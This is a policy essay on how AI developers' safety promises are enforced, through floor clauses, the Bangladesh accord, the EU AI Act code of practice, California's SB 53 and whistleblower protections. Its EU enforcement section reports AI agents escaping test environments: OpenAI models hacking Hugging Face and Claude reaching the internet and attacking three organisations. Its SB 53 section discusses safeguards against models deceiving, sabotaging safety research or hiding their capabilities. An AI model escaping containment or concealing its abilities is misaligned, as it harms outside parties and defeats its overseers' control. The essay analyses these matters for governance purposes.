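A company that agrees to follow the strictest signatory's standard cannot know what it will have to do next year. It may refuse to sign, or it may press the strictest signatory to promise less.

Invented numbers can illustrate both effects. Suppose signing is worth 5 in trust and goodwill to each of three developers, A, B and C. Reporting within 24 hours costs 1 for A, 3 for B and 8 for C, because A already has staff on duty all night and C would have to hire them. A and B would sign, but C would not, so it would have no deadline. Under a floor clause, C would have to report only within 15 days, which might cost it 1, so it would sign.

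If A reduces its promise to 72 hours, which would cost C 4, C signs and all three companies report within 72 hours. A has promised less, as predicted in the objection, but C must now report within three days instead of the 15 that a floor clause would have allowed. Whether the public is better off depends on which company is more likely to have a serious incident.

The rule could also encourage careful companies to make promises, since their rivals would have to match them. But A could exploit this by making promises that are easy for it to keep but hard for C, whether or not they do much for safety.

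A notice period would make the obligation more predictable. A's new promise might bind the others only after 90 days, giving them time to prepare, object or leave. Similarly, the World Bank Group puts each draft revision of its standards through a 45-day public consultation, according to IFC's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Guidelines*. But an AI company could use the notice period to release a new model before the stricter rule took effect.

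A published register could list every promise that counts, with its date, scope and earlier versions, so that C could read what it was taking on before it signed. The agreement could also bind each company only to the promises on the register when it signs, unless it consents to later additions. This would remove most of the uncertainty, though some companies might respond by registering as little as possible.

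The third safeguard is a ban on lowering a promise without stated reasons. This ban alone would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, because Anthropic explained that decision at length. The World Bank Group's version is stronger because the reasons must show that the weaker level still protects people. Someone other than the company would need to judge that, as the lender does in project finance. A strict ban might make companies cautious about promising anything they had not tried, so letting them mark a new promise as a trial for a fixed period would help.

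A milder arrangement would keep the floor clause and regularly raise the common minimum to the median of what signatories promise. In the example, the new minimum would be 72 hours. Only C would have to change, and A could not impose its own standard on everyone. This looks easier to sign than a rule that follows the strictest company, but it would still give companies some reason to make weaker promises.

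### The Bangladesh accord

Garment brands have accepted much stronger enforcement than AI developers have. The Rana Plaza factory building in Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Three weeks later, brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract covering the factories that supplied the brands.

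An independent safety inspector directed the inspections and decided what each factory had to repair. The brands had to make their suppliers complete the repairs on a fixed schedule, and had to agree to commercial terms that let the factories afford the work. If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. The inspector sent each report to management and worker representatives within two weeks and published it within six.

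The accord also let a brand's existing inspections count towards the joint programme if the accord's inspector judged that they met or exceeded the programme's standards. Even then, the inspector's staff had to visit every factory at least once. An AI agreement could use the same rule, with an external evaluator deciding whether a developer's own tests are as strict as the common ones.

Workers gained two protections relevant to reporting breaches. If they reasonably believed that their work or a building was unsafe, they had the right to refuse the work or leave the building without losing pay, and brands had to require their suppliers to respect that right. Workers could also complain confidentially to the safety inspector, who did not work for the factory or the brand.

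Global Deal's *Achieving effective human rights due diligence in the garment and textile industry* reports that complaints from workers rose from about 11 in 2014 to almost 1,500 in 2021, and attributes the rise to growing trust. The accord's training programme probably contributed too, since it taught workers how to use the complaint procedure.

The protection had limits. The International Labor Rights Forum's *Calling for Remedy* describes a policy of always acting on reports of retaliation against workers who raised safety concerns. Yet the RMG Sustainability Council's *Archive of complaints closed by Accord* includes a complaint from a worker who asked to keep a job at the factory, then withdrew the complaint for fear of retaliation. Prothom Alo's *Complaints about safety in Bangladesh factories hit high* reported that the accord had resolved about a third of complaints and that a similar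 number fell outside its remit. The complaints procedure has covered matters beyond health and safety since November 2025, according to the International Accord's *Statement* (2025).

### Two brands go to arbitration

A dispute between signatories went first to a committee of up to three union members, up to three company members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take it to binding arbitration, and courts in the losing company's home country could enforce the award.

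The unions used this procedure against two brands in July and October 2016. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time and had not agreed on terms that made the repairs affordable (Levine and Ambast 2020, *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*). Both brands denied the allegations.

The committee could not agree on either case. In the second, its three union members found merit in the charge and its three brand members found none. The brands then argued that without a committee decision there was nothing to appeal, so the arbitrators could not hear the claims. The tribunal rejected this argument in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). If it had accepted the argument, the brands on the committee could have blocked any arbitration by voting together.

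Careless drafting caused further difficulty. The accord did not specify where an arbitration would take place, which country's law applied or who would appoint the presiding arbitrator if the parties disagreed. The parties settled most of this between themselves, but the tribunal was not complete until February 2017. The 2018 version of the accord named The Hague, Dutch law and the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

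The unions also wanted the brands' names and the documents published, while the brands wanted even the existence of the cases kept confidential. The tribunal released basic information and redacted orders but withheld the brands' names, which spared them much of the reputational damage that a public finding might have caused.

Both cases ended in settlements, the first in December 2017 and the second in January 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The tribunal never ruled on whether the brands had broken the accord. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that the brands met all the settlement terms, including paying more than $2.3 million towards factory repairs.

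This was a substantial result for a joint safety commitment, but the first case took 17 months to settle. Although the unions had free legal representation, they still paid an initial deposit of €150,000 across the two cases (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Termination Order*, 2018), which an individual worker could hardly have afforded.

### Did binding terms keep brands away?

These clauses kept some companies away. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigns for garment workers, says Gap helped draft an earlier binding agreement but refused to sign it in 2012 and kept its own programme. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* noted at the time that Gap and Walmart had not joined the Bangladesh accord when it began.

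But more than 200 companies had signed by the time the arbitrations started, and nearly 200 signed the 2018 version after two brands had faced claims. The International Accord, the successor agreement that also extends to Pakistan, began with 77 brands in September 2021 and had 300 by September 2026, the most so far.

The accord is good evidence that companies will accept binding arbitration, at least after a disaster and under pressure from campaigners. It is weaker evidence that they will agree to match the strictest signatory, because it did not require this. The brands agreed to a common standard that an independent inspector applied, and one brand's private promises did not raise the duties of another.

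A binding agreement also lasts only as long as companies keep renewing it. Hugo Boss declined to renew its part in the Pakistan programme in January 2026, saying its internal audits would continue. After months of criticism, it agreed to return in January 2027, according to Textalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026). The current agreement in Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026, and by August factories there had completed an average of 81% of the required repairs, though hundreds still had outstanding hazards, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026).

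### Where the comparison with AI fails

The accord worked partly because the brands had signed with unions, which had their own reasons to bring a claim. A pledge among AI developers has no such party. A rival could complain, but it might not if it had breaches of its own to hide.

The brands were also separate companies from the factories they policed, so they could threaten to take their orders elsewhere. An AI developer would have to impose the rules on itself. Its large customers could apply similar pressure, but an agreement among developers doesn't oblige those customers to do so.

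Building inspectors could check for overloaded columns or corroded supports using established engineering standards, but researchers still disagree about how to show that an AI model is safe. An arbitrator could therefore rule on a missed reporting deadline far more easily than on whether safeguards were adequate. The process would also need to be much faster, because a developer might release several models and rewrite its safety framework more than once in the 17 months it took to settle the first arbitration.

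The right to refuse unsafe work would also achieve less in AI. A garment worker who walks out of a cracked building is immediately safer. If an engineer refuses to work on a dangerous model, colleagues can carry on, and the people at risk are mostly outside the company and may not know anything is wrong. The confidential complaint to an independent inspector is probably the more useful part of the accord to copy for AI, provided the inspector can demand a remedy.

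## The EU code of practice and the AI Act

In the European Union, a statute can back AI safety promises, whereas the Bangladesh accord relied on a contract between brands and unions. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, binds any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks.

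The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. They must also have adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

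The Act states the duties in general terms, and a code of practice published on 10 July 2025 fills in the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk, and two other chapters cover transparency and copyright. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

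### Who has signed, and what the others must show

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The safety chapter matters little to many of these companies because they are too small. The experts who chaired its drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk, though they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold.

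xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

A company that hasn't signed the code must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, what safety measures it has taken and how they satisfy the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. Meta declined to sign the code but may therefore still be assessed against it. It can also expect more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it complies.

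A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time. It then loses the easier way of showing compliance but keeps all its duties under the Act. A company that withdrew from the 2023 White House pledge would have had no such duties.

### What a framework must contain

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter of the code. Each signatory must write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The framework must describe the safeguards needed at each tier and explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far.

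A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. This is a broader stopping rule than some companies had adopted on their own. But each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code requires it to justify those criteria, which gives the AI Office something to challenge.

The framework has to be "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice, so the standard should rise as the field learns more. A competitor clause, by contrast, lets a company lower its standard when a rival is careless. The chapter does make one comparison with rivals, exempting a company from the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. That seems reasonable for theft, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

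The code has no general rule for conflicts between a company's promises, but it requires signatories to carry out what their frameworks contain. If a company's framework promises six weeks of outside testing, the company should do six weeks, even though the code suggests only 20 business days for most evaluations. This requirement works much like a floor clause. However, it covers only the framework that the company submits under the code, so the AI Office would find it harder to hold OpenAI to its separate Preparedness Framework.

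A company can weaken its framework, provided that it still meets the code. It must record when, how and why it made each change. At least once a year after releasing a model, or sooner if there is reason to think the framework is failing, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The review must list every instance in which the company did not follow the framework and explain why. The code requires the company to send the AI Office its framework and any updates, but doesn't mention sending this review.

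### Outside tests and incident reports

Before a release, external evaluators must test the model alongside the company's own staff. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company must give them enough time, computing power and access. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

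A company can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the new model scores no higher on relevant capability tests than an earlier model that qualifies as a reference, and is about as safe. The second is when the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm and run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

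| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Somebody's death | 10 days |
| Serious injury or illness, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment | 15 days |

Suppose a company learns on 1 March that somebody has stolen its model's weights. It must submit a first report by 6 March, covering what happened, who was harmed and what it plans to do. Until the incident is resolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 1 May, a final report with an analysis of the causes is due by 30 June. The code allows later first reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

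### What the AI Office sees and the public does not

The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. It also receives a report on each model, normally by the day of release. The company may redact this report only where national security law requires it. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must also include all the test results needed to understand those risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. On request, the company must also supply records of its key safety decisions.

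The public may see much less than the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove security details and sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish incident reports. A researcher who reads only the summaries could miss a broken promise that the AI Office would notice by comparing the full framework with the full model report.

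Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail would help an attacker. But the AI Office depends on what companies choose to write down, so it may not learn of a skipped test unless an employee reports it.

### Protection for people who report

The chapter protects employees less than it first appears to. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists seven examples of what indicates one. These include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks with reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

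The code lists both examples only as indicators of a healthy culture, joined by "and/or", although *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, describes them as commitments. A company could therefore argue that it has a healthy culture because it meets other indicators. Dismissing an employee for talking to the AI Office would be good evidence against that claim, but the code doesn't flatly forbid the dismissal.

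The code gives some outside evaluators a firmer promise. Signatories "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who test models already on the market and publish what they find. Evaluators must follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This promise may not stop a company from quietly hiring a different evaluator next time.

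Employees get their main protection from the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which each member state has had to write into national law. The AI Act extends the Directive to people who report breaches of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). This protection did not apply automatically to such reports until 2 August 2026 (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

The Directive covers many people besides permanent staff. *Whistleblowing and the EU AI Act*, a guide by Koivula and Koch, lists contractors, suppliers, shareholders, managers, trainees, job applicants and former staff. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report, and people who help someone make one. It applies regardless of citizenship, provided EU law governs the working relationship.

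A person who reports needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information is true and shows a breach, not proof that the company broke the law. If the employer then dismisses or demotes that person, it has to show that the report was not the reason. A worker who wins can get the job back with full back pay. Workers may also disclose trade secrets when this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

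There are three routes for a report:

- **Inside the company.** Organisations with at least 50 employees must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
- **To a public authority.** A worker can go straight to the authority that the member state has designated, without trying the company first, or can use both routes at once.
- **To the press or the public.** The Directive protects this only in certain cases, such as when an earlier report has brought no adequate response in time, or when there is an imminent danger to the public.

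If an engineer reports a breach to a national authority on 1 March and hears nothing, the engineer can normally go public after 1 June and keep the protection. In exceptional cases the authority has six months to respond. The rules on public disclosure differ between member states, so it would be wise to get legal advice before going public.

The AI Office has had its own reporting tool since November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who work with a provider of general-purpose models in any professional role can use it anonymously to send documents in any EU language and to answer follow-up questions. The AI Office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case.

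Reports made through this tool go to the AI Office, which alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Yet Koivula and Koch, writing before the new protection took effect, expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to Brussels. They thought direct reports to EU bodies would probably be possible too. When they wrote, Ireland, where several American developers have offices, had not yet named a specialist authority for AI reports, though its general disclosures office could accept such reports.

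The scope of the protection is also uncertain. Breaking the code does not automatically breach the Act, so an employee who sees the company skip a promised test needs reason to believe that this also breaks the law. Koivula and Koch found it unclear whether the Directive covers risks from models a company uses only internally. This gap is serious because those may be its most capable models.

Where an employee works may matter even more. If an engineer in Dublin on an Irish contract and an engineer in San Francisco on a Californian contract both see the same test skipped, they can use the AI Office's tool equally easily. For protection against dismissal, the Dublin engineer can rely on the Directive, but the San Francisco engineer would probably have to look to American law, including California's SB 53.

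### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties that had applied for a year. It can demand information, test models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million up to €15 million.

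Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can require a company to provide access to a model's weights and source code, and any level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging of the inspectors' activity, which could reveal which dangers they are looking for.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it finds a breach on first examination and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Before it can impose a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the breach to act. The Commission can also make a company's promises legally binding, and can reopen a closed case if the company breaks them. Neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul commitments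 had this legal force.

The procedure carries some risk for people who report. After the preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and experts can usually see the Commission's unredacted file, which might include a whistleblower's documents. They are not allowed to pass the documents on to the company, and the Commission can withhold documents in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would do too much harm. An anonymous report may still be safer.

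The AI Office also needs enough staff to use these powers. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting called for the office's AI safety unit to have 100 staff. They described the existing staff as exceptional but constantly working to urgent deadlines.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first major cases may concern AI agents that escaped their test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during security tests and attacked three organisations. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

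The Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. It plans to open formal proceedings in December but may wait until January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 4 December a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment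 and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face.

The lawyers' reading fits the words of the definition better, at least for a model that never goes on sale, because the definition contains no exception for a model that escapes. Their reading is weaker if the company already sells the model or releases it later. In guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run and requires risk assessment from then on. On that view, a badly isolated test could be a failure to manage the risks of a model being developed for the market. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents showed a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

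Both companies also signed the code, which explicitly covers development before release, so they could not easily argue that nobody expected them to manage risks during testing. However, the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. Timing could cause another dispute, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

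### Australia's plan

Australia is considering a similar system after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise frontier developers for breaking mandatory safety rules, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. The government has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the companies it would cover. It accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to explore protections for reporting incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The model for these protections is Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which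 restrict how the authorities can use information against the company that disclosed it. Such rules might encourage companies to report incidents sooner, but they would not clearly protect an employee who reports one that the company wants to hide.

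## California's SB 53 and the contest over other US laws

Many of the people who could report a broken promise by OpenAI or Anthropic work in California, where the EU's protections would probably not help them. The state's own law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch", relying mainly on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

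### A duty to follow one's own rules

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue of more than $500 million, counting its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards.

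The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

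When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

Frontier developers of any size have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines an incident narrowly. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a company that signed the EU code must report the theft to the AI Office within five days, but California's incident rule doesn't require it to tell the state.

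The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and avoid misleading statements.

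The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine it up to about $600 million.

### Why a stronger promise carries more legal risk

Suppose company A's framework promises six weeks of outside testing before every release, while company B's promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate". If A releases a model after five weeks of testing and B releases one after none, A has broken the law but B probably hasn't. A lawyer who cared only about avoiding penalties would advise A to write its next framework more like B's.

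Real frameworks show the same difference. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could compare the two numbers. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That statement describes an approach to outside testing, as the statute requires, but would be very hard to break.

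A company can also change a commitment in its framework before breaking it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

There are reasons to accept this weakness. Gallagher cites the AI policy analyst Dean Ball, who argued that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Companies may also write firm promises to reassure customers and their own staff. A legal duty to follow a framework also adds something to a voluntary promise if the framework contains a promise firm enough to enforce, though SB 53 itself gives companies little reason to write one.

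### Two documents, and which one binds

Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep a voluntary safety policy alongside a framework written for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the legal requirements. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a compliance document designed to meet "baseline legal requirements".

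One reason for the split is that the companies and California define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence. An attack that killed 200 people would fall short of both definitions but far exceed California's threshold. A company that used only its own definition might therefore leave out disasters that the law covers.

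A second document also limits a company's legal exposure, since the company can put ambitious promises outside the text that the state enforces. This isn't necessarily cynical, because companies might publish fewer aspirations if each one carried a penalty. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described another drawback of binding rules, saying they created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

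OpenAI's compliance framework has no rule for which of the two documents takes precedence when they differ. It states only that they "together describe OpenAI's practices". Anthropic separates its voluntary policy from its legal one without ranking them. If a company's voluntary policy promises six weeks of outside testing and its compliance framework promises two, the company could test for three weeks and break the voluntary policy while still meeting the framework that binds it in California.

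The Attorney General might still have two arguments. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so a company that publicly claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could violate that ban. The statute also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and doesn't say whether a company can have only one, so a voluntary policy might count too. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is as simple as showing that a company broke its designated framework.

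Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy. Gallagher says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

The arrangement mattered within eight weeks, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. SB 53 did not prevent this because the commitment was in the voluntary policy. Even if it had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reason for the change.

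### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026, and within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had not yet published its separate compliance framework, so the accusation concerned the Preparedness Framework.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wasn't certain that the model had reached that level. But the model had passed the warning thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests, which covered hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI therefore applied its High safeguards against misuse.

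The allegation concerned a different danger, that the model might act against its developer. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

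OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

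The system card weakens this defence. In it, OpenAI admits that the existing wording could suggest that any High cyber model used internally needs the safeguards, whatever its autonomy. It also admits that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. OpenAI reviewed the activity of models used inside the company after the fact, which it said would not meet its own standard for internal safeguards.

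The same document reports that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours on difficult cyber tasks. This doesn't prove the model could have carried out a long plan of its own inside OpenAI, but it makes the missing test more important. The Midas Project made a similar point about an earlier, less capable OpenAI model, which had topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

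Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Based on the wording alone, the critics seem to have the better case. OpenAI published its narrower reading on the day it released the model, although it could have amended the framework beforehand. The good-faith exemption might not help OpenAI, because it applies to misleading statements and not to a failure to follow the framework. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading, or treat an honest mistake about unclear wording as a minor violation.

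The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher complained after 20 March that nobody was making the companies follow their rules.

OpenAI promised to clarify the wording, and by August it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). But the compliance framework it published in May could matter more in a future dispute. That framework has a separate set of tiers for loss of control and no rule that a high cyber rating triggers safeguards against a model's own misconduct. If OpenAI released the same model today, the Midas Project might have no comparable promise to cite under SB 53.

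### Who can report a breach

SB 53 protects a report if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation. An employee with such cause who reported a suspected breach in the Codex case would therefore have been protected even if OpenAI's reading of the framework was later upheld.

SB 53 gives the strongest protections to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53. They may also report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule.

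The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. A report to the press does not qualify. A developer may not retaliate against an employee for making such a report or use a contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to prevent it.

Other employees must rely on an older Californian law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Kodama and Chen explain that it protects any California-based employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken a state or federal law and reports this to a government agency or a suitable person inside the company. Reporting a breach of the compliance framework is protected because SB 53 makes such a breach unlawful, but reporting a breach of a purely voluntary policy may not be. The two-document practice can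 therefore disadvantage employees as well as the public.

| What the person reports | Covered employee | Other employee in California | Contractor or external evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of SB 53, including the compliance framework | Protected | Protected | Not mentioned |
| A catastrophic danger, with no breach of law | Protected | Not protected by these rules | Not mentioned |
| A breach of a voluntary policy only | Protected if it reveals such a danger | Not protected by these rules | Not mentioned |

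SB 53's whistleblower rules refer only to employees, whereas the EU Directive also names contractors, suppliers and former staff. A developer that stopped using a contractor or external evaluator for reporting it would therefore not clearly be breaking these rules. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the statute doesn't protect members of the public who do so.

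Another gap affects an engineer in San Francisco who sends documents to the EU's AI Office, because SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators as recipients. Section 1102.5 refers to "a government or law enforcement agency", which might include a foreign regulator. However, it covers only suspected breaches of American law, so reporting a breach of the AI Act alone would be risky.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that something is wrong to use the channel. But the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief, so an honest employee with weak evidence could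 use the channel properly and still lack protection if the company worked out who had sent the report.

Suppose a covered employee tells the Attorney General on 1 March that the company skipped a promised test, and the company dismisses the employee for poor performance on 15 March. The employee has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, but not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Poor reviews from the previous year might be enough to prove this, but criticism that began the day after the report probably would not.

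The employee can ask for a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover reasonable legal fees. These provisions don't allow the employee to sue for the civil penalty or force the company to run the skipped test.

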